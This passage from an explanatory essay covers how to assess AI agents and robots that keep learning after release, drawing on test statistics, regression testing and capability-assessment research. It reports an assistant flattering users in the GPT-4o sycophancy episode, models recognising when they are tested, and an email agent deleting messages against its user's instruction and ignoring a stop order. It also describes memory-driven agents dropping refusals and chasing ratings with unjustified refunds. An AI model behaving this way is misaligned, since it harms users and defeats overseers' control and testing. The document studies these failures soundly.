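The results also give little evidence about tasks other than the three tested. The homes and objects were new to the robots, but Figure had already trained them on each task elsewhere. Figure also decided what "tidy" meant, so the robots didn't have to work out whether a jigsaw on the floor was rubbish or something a person was still working on. An overall success rate of 56% can also hide large differences between tasks. For example, hypothetical rates of 85%, 60% and 24% would average about 56%.

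The robot had the same parameters in the thirtieth home as in the first. This makes the result much easier to interpret, but leaves open how a robot would behave after a year of learning one family's habits. Figure cautions that it hasn't solved general humanoid robotics. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* adds that a product in daily use would have to cope with children, pets, stairs and hot appliances.

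### An update that users liked

A tester can run many trials of an assistant and still measure the wrong thing. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

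OpenAI's pre-release offline evaluations didn't catch the update's sycophancy, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Human testers were told to look at tone and style, but not explicitly to look for sycophancy. Some remarked that the model seemed slightly "off". OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one, and people liked the new one. The company trusted those results over the testers' unease.

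Adding more users to the A/B test would only have given OpenAI a more precise estimate of how much people liked the update, and their liking it was part of the problem. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. An answer that feels supportive can do harm if the user hears it every evening for a month, and a rating given right after the answer won't reflect that.

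The bill-paying assistant could fail in the same way. Suppose its user writes, "I'm fairly sure I've paid the electricity." An assistant that has learned to please agrees and skips the bill, and the user gives it a thumbs up for leaving them one less thing to do. To catch this, a tester can run the same inbox with and without that remark and compare both results with the bank statement. The remark should not affect whether the assistant recognises an unpaid bill. This test takes little effort, but nobody will write it unless they suspect sycophancy, so a vague complaint from a tester is worth turning into a specific test before release.

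*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) discusses how recent language models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Test results mean less if a model then behaves differently with real users.

### Choosing tasks, homes and repeats

A tester with a limited budget has to choose which tasks to test. To predict how often the robot will satisfy its owners, the tester should include each task about as often as owners will set it. Before release the company can only estimate these frequencies, perhaps from interviews or a small home trial. It should give the robot instructions in the owners' own words, without tidying them up.

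A test built this way will contain very few dangerous tasks. Owners may ask the robot to tidy the living room a hundred times for every time they ask it to move someone's medicine, but a mistake with the medicine matters more. The tester therefore needs a second set of trials, weighted towards tasks where a mistake would be serious. The results of the two sets should be reported separately, because a combined failure rate would not match what owners experience.

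Choosing test homes involves a similar trade-off. Testing in a random sample of likely customers' homes lets the company estimate how often the robot will succeed for those customers. Testing in homes chosen for being difficult, such as those with a steep staircase or a nervous dog, reveals faults sooner but underestimates that success rate. Choosing homes to cover every pair of listed household features also helps reveal faults, but the success rate from those tests doesn't estimate how often the robot will succeed in customers' homes.

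The number of repeats depends on how much the homes differ. The table shows four ways to divide 420 trials, again with an illustrative correlation of 0.1 and a success rate of 56%.

| Homes | Trials in each | Margin of error on the overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42 | ±10.7 points |
| 30 | 14 | ±7.2 points |
| 140 | 3 | ±5.2 points |
| 420 | 1 | ±4.7 points |

Most of the gain comes from increasing the number of homes from 10 to 140. Each extra home requires another rental and another trip with the robot, so a company could reasonably stop at 140.

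One trial per home can't distinguish a robot that works half the time in every home from one that always works in half the homes and never in the rest. A company could sell the second robot with a trial week and take it back from the homes where it fails, but the first would annoy every customer. To tell them apart, testers need to repeat trials in the same home. Figure's test averaged 14 trials per home, which leaves a margin of error of about 26 percentage points either way on a single home's success rate. *RoboLab* (2026), a set of simulated robot tasks, gives a margin of about 30 points for ten trials of one task and recommends at least 100 trials for any claim about an individual task.

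Testers can somewhat reduce the number of trials they need. *Physical AI* describes a method for comparing two robot models that lets the tester stop as soon as the answer is clear, which saves up to 32% of the trials. Simulation can also replace some real trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) examines how to add many simulated trials to a few real ones and still get a valid interval for real performance. The saving depends on how well the simulator predicts real results. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that one such method saves up to a quarter of the real trials when the two agree closely, and none when they are unrelated.

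Repeating a test of the assistant takes little effort and is useful because the same request can get a different answer each time. Most of the effort goes into building realistic inboxes. A thousand runs on one invented inbox show how consistently the assistant handles that inbox, but not how it would handle another user's bills.

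## Judging old evidence after the system has learned

If an assistant completes a thousand test runs on realistic inboxes without failing, those runs are evidence about the assistant as it was when tested. Six months later, after it has learned from its user, an assessor has to decide how much of that evidence still applies. Engineers face a similar decision whenever they change an ordinary program, and they have a good method for making it.

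### Choosing which tests to repeat

Regression testing means rerunning tests after a change to check that the change hasn't harmed anything that used to work. According to the survey *Regression testing minimization, selection and prioritization*, test suites tend to grow as software evolves, and running every test often becomes impractical. Engineers therefore look for the tests that are relevant to the latest change.

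When a program changes, a selection of its tests is safe if it finds every error in the new version that the full set would find. It is precise if it leaves out the tests that the change can't affect. Rerunning every test is always safe but rarely precise.

Engineers choose which tests to rerun by using change-impact analysis, which traces the possible effects of a change through the program. Suppose a programmer at a bank changes the function that works out when a payment is due. The analysis finds every function that uses due dates, then every function that uses those functions, and so on until it reaches the tests. The engineers rerun the tests for late fees and reminders but skip the one for the login page. *Efficient Incremental Code Coverage Analysis for Regression Test Suites* (2024) describes tools that automate this. The tools compare the code changes with a dependency graph of the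 last version (a map of which parts of the program use which), run the selected tests, and save an updated graph for next time.

Selective retesting can save a lot of work. In an example from *Managing Object-Oriented Integration and Regression Testing*, a coarse map showed that a change to one function might affect all five parts of a program. A finer map showed that the engineers had to retest only one other function, saving about 90% of the work. *Addressing the Regression Test Problem with Change Impact Analysis for Ada* (Jones, 2016) develops a safe selection method for high-criticality software and uses it to cut the number of test runs for an internet name server by 97%.

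The old result for the login page still counts because the login page does not depend, directly or indirectly, on what changed. To make this argument, the engineers need a complete list of changes and a map of what depends on what.

### Why learning leaves no such list

When an assistant learns by storing notes, an engineer can compare yesterday's memory file with today's and find the new line. It might read, "The user was pleased when I paid the plumber the same day." The engineer then knows what changed but has no record of which behaviour depends on it. The line could affect how the assistant treats this plumber, all tradesmen or every bill in the inbox.

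Comparing the model before and after its parameters change yields an enormous number of small numerical differences. Nearly every answer depends on a large share of the parameters, so the only safe choice is to rerun the whole test suite. The experts Brecker and colleagues interviewed had also found from experience that they very often need to reassess the entire system after each round of learning.

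Side effects can appear where nobody would think to look. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of a model that began to mention goblins more often after its developers rewarded it for a "Nerdy" conversational personality. An engineer choosing tests for a personality change would have been unlikely to include one for how often the model mentioned goblins.

A reviewer can read a short, simple change in full and still miss a harmful effect. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a program improve the procedure that a group of AI agents followed to write code. Under the new procedure, the agents made three separate attempts and then combined them into one answer. The share of requests for harmful code that the agents refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The combining step tended to choose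 the more detailed attempt, which for a harmful request was often the more harmful one.

### What 3,000 clean runs are worth

An assessor who can't tell which results a change affects can still estimate how much the doubt matters. Suppose the bill-paying assistant handled 3,000 test inboxes before release without a mistake. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate is probably below 0.1%. To estimate the chance of failure on the very next run, the assessor also needs a starting assumption about the failure rate p. A uniform prior treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the tests begin. After n clean runs, the assessor weights each value by (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that it would have produced such a record. The average is then

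∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. For 3,000 clean runs this is about 0.03%. For a system with no tests at all it is 50%.

The assistant then learns from its user for a month. Let q be the chance that this has made the old evidence irrelevant, and r the chance of failure if it has. The chance that the next run fails becomes

(1 − q)/(n + 2) + qr

If q is 1% and the assessor treats the changed assistant as untested, with r at 50%, the estimated risk is 0.03% + 0.5%, or about 0.5%. This is sixteen times as high as the estimate would be with no doubt about the evidence.

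Setting r at 50% is pessimistic, since an assistant that has learned one bad habit will still pay most bills correctly. If r is 5%, the risk is about 0.08%, which is still two and a half times the original figure.

The term qr doesn't contain n, so no amount of testing before release can reduce it. With three million clean runs instead of 3,000, the first estimate would still be 0.5%. Under those assumptions, after about 200 clean runs the doubt about learning is already larger than the doubt left over from testing. A company that wants stronger evidence about a learning system should therefore spend its money on showing that q is small, or on testing the system again after it has learned.

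A few new tests can help a lot, depending on what the learning might have done. The table shows the estimated chance of failure on the next run, with q at 1% before any new tests.

| If the old evidence is irrelevant | After learning | After 10 new clean runs | After 30 new clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure rate is equally likely | 0.53% | 0.041% | 0.034% |
| The assistant fails 5% of the time | 0.083% | 0.063% | 0.044% |

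Ten passed tests in a row nearly rule out severe damage from learning, because a severely damaged assistant would probably have failed at least one. However, an assistant that fails 5% of the time has a 60% chance of passing all ten. Slight damage adds less risk than severe damage, but detecting it takes many more tests.

Doubt about the old evidence also grows with each update. If the assistant updates itself every night, and each update has an independent 1% chance of making the old evidence irrelevant, the evidence has a 74% chance of still being relevant after a month. With r at 50%, the chance of failure on the next run would be about 13%.

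Nobody has measured q for a household assistant, and 1% is only an illustration. The real value presumably depends on what the system learns and how, but incidents and experiments at each level of learning show that it can be much higher than 1%.

### An agent that lost an instruction in mid-session

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that people connect to their email, calendars and other accounts. In February 2026 it deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes her account. For weeks she had used the agent on a small "toy" inbox, where it suggested what to delete and waited for her approval. She then told it to check her real inbox in the same way and added, "don't action until I tell you to." It began deleting anyway. She ordered it to stop from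 her phone, but this had no effect, and she had to run to her computer to shut it down.

The likely cause was the size of the inbox. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that the emails take up room in the agent's context window. When the window fills, the software compresses the older contents, a step called compaction, and loses some detail. Yue believes her instruction disappeared in this step.

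On this account, the model's parameters stayed the same, but its system state changed partway through a single session. The weeks of good results came from sessions that never reached compaction, so further weeks on the toy inbox wouldn't have revealed the problem, though one test with a large inbox might have. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that speakers at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona discussed the incident and asked how anyone could test such systems rigorously.

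The explanation isn't certain. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's files, and wondered whether she had missed one. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it replied that it did and had violated it. The reply is weak evidence that the rule was in its context during the deletions, because her question had just restated the rule.

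The agent then wrote the rule into its memory file, whose contents survive compaction. That makes another loss less likely, but the model could still fail to follow a rule in its context. A shield that blocks any deletion the user hasn't approved would be safer, because it doesn't depend on the model's memory.

Of the three levels of learning, context is probably the easiest to check. An assessor can add emails to a test inbox until compaction occurs, then read the compressed text to see whether it still contains every limit the user stated. The assessor can then let the agent continue and see whether it still asks for approval.

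### Memories that change what an agent refuses

Shao and colleagues tested whether stored experience can undo an agent's safety training while the model's parameters stay fixed. Their agent, which ran on the large programming model Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through three rounds of ordinary software repairs and wrote down strategies that had helped. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code, with and without the stored strategies.

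| | Without stored strategies | With stored strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Harmful requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% |

Before the repairs, an assessor would have expected the agent to refuse all but about one in 170 harmful requests. Afterwards, it failed to refuse almost half of such requests, although none of its experience came from harmful tasks.

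A second experiment looked at agents that learn which actions earn good ratings. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback they received. In one medical case, the history favoured reassuring the patient, and the agent recommended deep breathing to somebody who had been shot. None of the seven language models behaved unsafely in any case without a memory, but leading models did so in more than 60% of cases when they had one. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, this figure shows how easily a misleading memory can influence a model, but not how often such memories arise in normal use.

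Shao and colleagues also simulated 100 rounds of customer service to see how the problem develops, giving the agent ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable through round 50 but much less safe by round 60. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between those two tests and received a high rating. From then on, it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. Ten requests per test is a small sample, but the logs make this explanation convincing.

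The same thing could happen to the bill-paying assistant. Suppose it once pays an overdue invoice without asking, and the user thanks it. If it learns from this that users like it to pay without asking, its earlier tests no longer show that it will ask about an unfamiliar account. Because a single message could cause this change, an assessor can't assume that q grows slowly and evenly with time.

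Agents can also store tools they have written. In another of the experiments, each agent did a harmless task and then a similar one that carried a security risk, where it could reuse its tool from the first task. Averaged over eight models, the second task ended unsafely in 65.5% of cases. One agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records and later used it on medical records, where the tool left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. The tool's success with customer records was not evidence that it was suitable for medical records.

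Telling the agents to treat memories as references and make their own decisions helped somewhat. The programming agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and the average rate of unsafe behaviour in the 40 cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. Neither measure returned to the level seen when the agents had no memory.

### Models that rewrite their own parameters

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a language model writes the material for its own further training. Given a passage, the model lists facts that follow from it. The system trains the model briefly on this list, then asks it questions about the passage without showing it the text. The system rewards lists that lead to better answers, so the model gradually learns to write more useful ones.

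Before training on the passages, the model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passages alone raised this only to 33.5%, but training on lists it wrote itself raised it to 47.0%, slightly higher than with lists written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. In a separate experiment with visual puzzles, 72.5% of SEAL's attempts succeeded when it chose its own training settings, compared with 20% before it had learned how to choose them. This experiment was small, with five attempts at each of eight puzzles that the researchers had selected as solvable.

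Zweiger and colleagues then gave the model one passage after another and, after each update, retested it on all the earlier ones. Its scores on those passages gradually declined, an effect called catastrophic forgetting, although the model never collapsed completely. Even a successful update can therefore give an assessor reason to doubt older results. For example, if a robot learns to fold fitted sheets on Friday, Monday's test of its towel folding may no longer apply.

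Repeating every earlier test after every update soon becomes impractical. If each update teaches one lesson with its own test, the total number of tests after k updates is

1 + 2 + … + k = k(k + 1)/2

Over a year of nightly updates, this comes to 66,795 tests for one household. A company with 10,000 customers whose robots each learn separately would need about 668 million tests a year.

*STABLE* (2025) adds to SEAL a gate that checks each proposed update against set measures before it takes effect, and can reject the update or reduce its size. This resembles regression testing after every change, and it seems a sensible minimum for any system that modifies its own parameters. But the gate can't protect abilities it doesn't measure, so one that checks only general knowledge might accept an update that makes the model less willing to refuse harmful requests.

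That kind of loss also occurs in practice. Shao and colleagues examined models that invented their own coding problems and trained on the solutions. The models became less safe as training continued, even when the training material contained nothing explicitly harmful. The decline was gradual, unlike the refund habit. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before it trained on its own problems. A plausible reason, given by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is that a model's safety training and its other abilities share the same parameters, and nothing protects one from changes to the other.

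Most of the models in these parameter experiments were small and are now old, so the figures are weak evidence of how much a current model would forget. The direction of the effect is more likely to carry over, because large models also have shared parameters.

### How experts described the problem in 2022

Brecker and colleagues interviewed 26 experts in 25 interviews between August and November 2022. Fourteen worked on AI systems in industry, eight were researchers, and only four were assessors. The interviewers drew on these accounts to distinguish three ways an AI system changes. The last column of the table shows what an assessor would have to work with in each case.

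| Change | Typical causes | What the assessor has to work with |
|---|---|---|
| By accident | Flaws in the data, changes in the real world, new hardware | Often nothing until results get worse |
| By update | Retraining, new data, added features | A date, and what the developers meant to change |
| By design | The system learns from use | The knowledge that it will change, but not when or how |

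Classical regression testing suits only changes made through updates, and even these are difficult. Several experts reported that they couldn't predict how new data would affect a model, and that many organisations avoided retraining for this reason. A system designed to keep learning may also start its next round of learning before anybody has finished assessing the last one.

The experts had trouble telling desirable changes from undesirable ones. An assistant that asks fewer questions may have learned which bills are routine, or it may have learned to stop asking. The assessor can't tell which from the number of questions alone, and has to look at which questions have disappeared. The experts found the existing tools for detecting changes expensive and limited, and the tools usually raised an alarm only after behaviour had changed.

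These findings also cast doubt on fixed-term certificates. Data protection certificates under European law can last three years, with yearly checks, if the system doesn't change substantially. Brecker and colleagues argue that this condition isn't enough for AI because it ignores changes in the system's surroundings. They recommend setting each system's certification period according to how quickly its inputs and surroundings change.

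The study reports opinions and experiences, so it can't show how common these problems are. The interviews also took place before agents with long-term memories were widely available. Shao and colleagues' findings cast doubt on one of the study's more hopeful suggestions. Brecker and colleagues expect change to make assessment results more reliable in most cases, since learning systems aim to improve, but Shao and colleagues' agents became less safe because they pursued better results.

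### Would freezing the system solve the problem?

An obvious response is to stop the system from learning after release. The 3,000 clean runs then remain evidence about the system as long as the tests match its use. Engineers can reproduce a failure, and a fault they find in one copy is likely to be in all the others. Changes inside the system also no longer contribute to q.

In practice, freezing usually means fixing only the model's parameters. OpenClaw lost Yue's instruction without retraining, and the programming agent's refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points while its parameters stayed fixed. So a company that advertises a frozen model may still be selling a system that learns. To freeze the whole system, the company would also have to erase the system's memory and start every request with an empty context.

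Freezing a system also doesn't protect it from changes in the world, such as the panic buying that disrupted Instacart's predictions. Brecker and colleagues cite Zillow, an American property company that used an algorithm to decide how much to pay for houses. The algorithm wasn't adjusted to changing market conditions and overestimated the houses' value. Zillow lost $304 million and closed its house-buying business in November 2021. Brecker and colleagues also object that static systems can often enter markets that exclude learning systems, even though assessors can't guarantee the long-term behavior of either.

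Freezing also has a drawback for the user. In the Oxford post's example, a programming assistant whose training ended in January has no information about software released in March, and repeats a mistake its users have corrected a hundred times. The owner of a frozen tidying robot would have to explain the jigsaw again every evening.

Some of what the user loses matters for safety. If the owner has told the assistant never to pay the builder before inspecting the work, erasing its memory overnight removes that limit. The next morning the assistant behaves exactly as it did in the tests before release, and may pay the builder before any inspection. Freezing keeps the old evidence valid but discards information that the tests never included.

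The case for freezing is therefore strongest for parameters. A company can collect feedback while the model stays fixed, then train, test and release a new version, which turns a change by design into a change by update. Brecker and colleagues warn that such delays lose part of the benefit of learning. That loss seems acceptable for now, since changes to parameters are so hard to undo.

For memory, it seems better to allow learning but keep it reversible. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest mechanisms that pause learning or roll it back when something looks wrong. Rolling back a memory file could be as simple as restoring last week's copy. The company should keep the user's explicit limits in a separate list, so restoring the file doesn't delete the rule about the builder along with the bad habit. Restoring the file won't recover money the assistant has already sent.

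### Signs that old evidence no longer holds

Some signs appear in the system's records before anything has gone wrong, while others appear only in its behaviour.

| Sign | Example | Old results in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The system enters a state that the tests never reached | The first compaction after tests on small inboxes | Whether it keeps to instructions from earlier in the session |
| An unusual action earns praise | The user thanks the assistant for paying without asking | Whether it asks before paying |
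| A stored tool or strategy gets a new use | A tool for customer records handles medical ones | Whether the tool is safe for its new purpose |
| The same request gets a different kind of answer | The assistant pays a new account that it used to query | How it handles unfamiliar accounts |
| An old skill gets worse after a new lesson | The robot learns to fold sheets and starts dropping towels | Everything it learned earlier |

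None of these signs proves that the system has become worse. If the user has confirmed the landlord's new account, for example, the assistant should stop questioning it. But the assessor can use each sign to decide which tests to repeat first, which partly makes up for the missing list of changes.

An assessor can look for changes in behaviour by repeating a fixed set of requests from time to time. It is best to do this on a copy of the system with learning switched off. Otherwise, as the Oxford post warns, the system may learn from the tests and become better at passing them without becoming safer.

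A large change is easy to find this way. If an agent's refusal rate has fallen to 54.4%, the chance that it will still refuse ten harmful requests in a row is about 0.2%. But if its failure rate on bills has risen from 0.03% to 0.5%, the assessor needs about 600 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one failure. The assessor should therefore choose fixed requests that mainly test behaviour that would do serious harm if it changed, such as paying strangers or deleting files.

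People can also misread a sign when it appears. One of the experts told Brecker and colleagues about a health system meant to detect certain illnesses from the way users walked. It had performed well in testing. When it later produced strange results for one person, the developers first suspected a faulty sensor. The sensor was working, but the person had a rare illness that the tests had never included.

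## Re-assessing one user's system by questioning it

If a fixed set of requests shows that a family's robot has changed, someone has to find out what it does now. A local garage can do this for a car, but Srivastava and Fainekos argue that what an engineer learns about one adapted robot helps little with the next.

Suppose the robot has started putting shoes in the laundry basket, and an engineer spends a week tracing this to something it learned from the teenagers. If 10,000 customers each needed one such investigation a year, the company would need about 200 engineers working full-time on these investigations.

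Some faults need much less work, such as a worn joint motor, which any technician can replace, or a bad update to a shared model, which causes similar trouble in every home. For what each system has learned by itself, Srivastava and Fainekos want assessment to show the user whether the system, as it is now, is safe for the task and home the user has in mind. They point to early work from Srivastava's group at Arizona State University, in which a program questions the system in place of the engineer.

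*Data-Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Taskable AI Systems*, a 2024 dissertation, sets four requirements for a program that assesses an AI system by questioning it. The program should describe the system in language the user understands, describe it accurately, work for many kinds of system, and require little of manufacturers, who might otherwise refuse to support it. An independent assessor could then examine a robot without seeing its maker's code, much as mechanics read fault codes through a car's diagnostic socket.

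### How the questions work

The program, called an assessment module, needs a list of the instructions the system accepts and a simulator in which the system can carry them out. It also needs a vocabulary of facts that the user understands, such as "the cup is on the table", with a way to check in the simulator whether each fact is true.

A question consists of a starting situation and a sequence of instructions. The system carries out the sequence in the simulator as far as it can, and the module records how many steps worked and which facts hold at the end. The module uses many such results to build a model of each ability, listing its preconditions (what must hold beforehand) and effects (what changes afterwards). The system doesn't need to represent the user's vocabulary or explain its reasoning.

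Questioning the system is more complicated than watching it at work and looking for patterns, but Verma (2024) warns in *Data Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Black-Box Taskable AI Systems* that methods which only watch can learn faulty models. Srivastava and Verma's tutorial, *User-Driven Capability Assessment of Taskable AI Systems*, gives the example of a robot that unloads packages. If every package in the recordings is brown, a program may conclude that the robot can unload only brown ones. A module that sets its own questions can test this by putting a white package on the truck.

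### One question about a cup

Suppose the vocabulary has five facts and the robot has four actions: pick up, put down, move and recharge. Before an action, each fact may have to be true, may have to be false, or may not matter. Afterwards, it may become true, become false or stay as it was. That makes 3 × 3 = 9 possibilities for each pair of a fact and an action. With 20 pairs, the number of candidate models is

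9²⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹

A computer checking a million of them a second would need about 385,000 years.

The module now queries what happens when the robot tries to pick up the cup while standing at the table with a charged battery and an empty arm. The robot succeeds in the simulator.

| Fact | Before | After | Possibilities left, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot is at the table | True | True | 4 |
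| The battery is charged | True | True | 4 |
| The arm is empty | True | False | 2 |
| The cup is on the table | True | False | 2 |
| The robot is holding the cup | False | True | 2 |

The action worked with a charged battery, so it can't require a flat one. The battery was still charged afterwards, so the action can't drain it either. That leaves two possible preconditions and two possible effects for the battery, which makes four combinations. The arm went from empty to full, so only one effect on the arm is possible, which leaves two combinations for the arm.

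This one question reduces the possible descriptions of "pick up" from 9⁵ = 59,049 to 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 128, ruling out 99.8% of them. The other three actions are unaffected, so the total number of candidates falls by the same proportion, to about 2.6 × 10¹⁶.

The module can then repeat the question with one fact changed each time: a flat battery, the robot in the hall, the cup on a shelf, or a book already in the robot's hand. If the robot fails all four times, it needs all four original conditions to pick up the cup. Eight candidates are left, but they make the same predictions. In some, picking up the cup also charges the battery, but the battery must already be charged, so no experiment could reveal the difference. The module has therefore described the ability as completely as this vocabulary allows, using five well-chosen questions.

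*Asking the Right Questions* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2019) leaves out such redundant combinations from the start. That leaves seven possibilities per pair instead of nine, or about 8 × 10¹⁶ candidates for this robot.

The module also has to find good questions by itself. It takes two partial models that differ in one place, such as whether picking up an object requires a charged battery, and uses planning software to search for a situation and a sequence of actions for which the two predict different results. If the system can carry out the sequence, the result contradicts at least one of them. The module then discards every complete model that contains a contradicted partial model.

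In one example, the module tells a delivery robot to load the same package onto a truck twice. The robot completes the first step but fails at the second because the package is no longer on the ground. If a system can't carry out a sequence, the module may have to look for another starting situation. In the worst case this search grows exponentially, but the number of questions grows only in proportion to the number of facts times the number of actions.

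### Planning puzzles and image-based games

Verma and colleagues tested the method on ten standard problems from a planning competition, with a simulated agent for each. The table shows four of them.

| Problem | Facts | Actions | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 5 | 3 | 17 |
| Logistics | 18 | 6 | 68 |
| Rovers | 82 | 9 | 370 |
| Freecell | 100 | 10 | 535 |

The module learned the correct model, and in nine of the ten problems a question took less than 25 milliseconds on average. FAMA, a method that learns from recordings, sometimes came close to the correct model sooner, but its accuracy rose and fell as it received more recordings, so it was hard to know when to stop.

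The researchers also tried two simulators, Sokoban and Doors, that output each situation as an image. They wrote an image classifier for every fact, and the module again learned the correct models, using an average of 201 questions for Sokoban and 252 for Doors.

These efficiency results are good, but each agent used the same kind of planning model that the module was designed to recover. A household robot that runs on a neural network may not contain such a model, and its behaviour may not fit one.

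### Abilities that nobody has listed

A list of the instructions a system can carry out isn't always a useful list of its abilities. For example, a robot's lowest-level commands might each turn one joint by a few degrees, and a complete description of them wouldn't help its owner decide whether to let it near the medicine.

In *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021) have the module work out the list of abilities itself. The module gives the system random tasks, records what happens, and translates the recording into the user's vocabulary. Whenever a fact changes, the module notes a possible ability. It then completes the description by asking whether the system can get from one situation to another, and lets the system choose the movements.

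They tested this on four simple video games. In one, modelled on *The Legend of Zelda*, the player's keystrokes are the actions, and the module discovered abilities such as defeating the monster. Larger game boards required more questions. Agents that followed a fixed policy usually needed more questions than agents that searched for a route, because many questions involved something they would never do under their policy.

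The researchers also checked whether people found the descriptions useful. They recruited 108 people online and kept the answers of 84. One group read descriptions of the keystrokes and the other read descriptions of six discovered abilities, and both had to work out how the player could get from one picture to another. The group that read about the abilities answered faster on all five questions and gave more correct answers. This is encouraging, although a small game with six abilities is much easier to understand than a household robot.

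A discovered list can also be incomplete. The method is certain to find every ability only as the number of recordings approaches infinity. If the robot never opens the oven during the recorded tasks, "open the oven" won't be on the list, and an owner could wrongly conclude that the robot can't do it.

### Actions that sometimes go wrong

Both versions assume that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) drops this assumption. In its example, a café robot that tries to pick up an item succeeds 70% of the time, loses its battery charge 20% of the time and changes nothing 10% of the time. The paper's module runs each question several times. It first learns which results are possible, then estimates how often each one occurs.

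They tried it on five simulated agents: the café robot, a warehouse robot, a driving agent, a first responder and a lift controller. The learned models were almost identical to the true ones and stayed accurate on test problems with twice as many objects as the training problem. On the four agents where a comparison was possible, the module needed at most 4% of the trials that a version of GLIB, an earlier method, took to reach its best accuracy. GLIB did slightly better only on the warehouse robot, which was a simple case.

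Rare results are harder to find. Each question ran five times, and each ability came up in at least two questions per fact, so a robot with five facts would provide at least 50 trials of each ability. In 50 trials, a result that occurs once in a hundred would have about a 60% chance of never appearing. The owner needs to know if that result is a dropped pan of hot soup, so an assessor should run many more trials of the abilities that could injure someone.

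### Asking only about what has changed

Re-assessing a system from scratch after every change would be wasteful, since most of the old description is probably still right. Differential assessment looks only for what has changed since the last assessment. Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava (2022), in *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents*, start with the old model and a short recording of the system's current behaviour. In their example, a planetary rover could collect rock samples with a half-charged battery before an update, but needs a full battery afterwards. Mission planners who don't know about the change could fail to collect enough samples.

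A new ability is fairly easy to notice. If the robot drives straight from the laboratory to the warehouse and the old model rules that out, that part of the model is out of date.

A lost ability is harder to notice, because a robot that can no longer do something just doesn't do it. Nayyar and colleagues therefore look for detours. If the old model includes a direct route to the warehouse but the robot now goes by way of the factory, the module compares the two routes and finds the first action where they differ. Either the robot can no longer perform the old route's action at that point, or that action no longer has the same effect. The module marks everything in the model about that action as uncertain, then asks questions only about those parts.

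They tested this on six planning problems, each with a recording of ten steps. Each entry in a model gives one fact's role before or after one action. For the results in the table, half of the entries in each old model were wrong.

| Problem | Entries in the model | Questions when starting again | Questions with differential assessment | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 20 | 15.0 | 6.5 | 57% |
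| Miconic | 36 | 32.0 | 7.7 | 76% |
| Satellite | 50 | 34.0 | 9.0 | 74% |
| Blocksworld | 52 | 40.0 | 11.4 | 72% |
| Termes | 134 | 115.0 | 27.0 | 77% |
| Rovers | 402 | 316.0 | 61.0 | 81% |

If each question took a minute in a detailed simulation of someone's flat, the questioning would take about an hour instead of more than five hours, based on the Rovers figures.

The table compares the methods at equal but imperfect accuracy. A module that starts again can continue until the whole model is correct, whereas differential assessment stops once it has checked the suspect parts. With up to 40% of the entries changed, differential assessment produced nearly accurate models for Gripper and Blocksworld. With more than half changed, its models were at least 70% accurate in five of the six problems, and with all entries changed, they were at least 50% accurate in all six. Nayyar and colleagues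 leave open how much change would justify starting again.

The errors occur because the module marks an entry as uncertain only when the recording conflicts with the old model. In a home, for example, a recording of the robot putting away toys will not conflict with the old description of how the robot handles medicine, so the module will keep that description even if it is now wrong. An assessor could reduce this risk by always marking entries that involve serious hazards as uncertain. That would add some questions, but far fewer than starting again.

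Looking for detours also works only if the system always takes the shortest route, so the researchers put their agents in a mode that guaranteed this. Srivastava and Fainekos observe that almost all practical planning software produces suboptimal behaviour. A robot might go through the factory because it planned badly. This would usually cause a false alarm and lead to a few unnecessary questions, but an owner whose robot wanders a lot would save far fewer questions.

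Even so, differential assessment provides a list of what has changed, which is part of what regression testing lacks for learning systems. The list describes abilities rather than code or parameters, so the owner can understand it too.

### When the answers mislead

A model can be consistent with every answer and still mislead its user. An assessor can look for signs of some of the causes.

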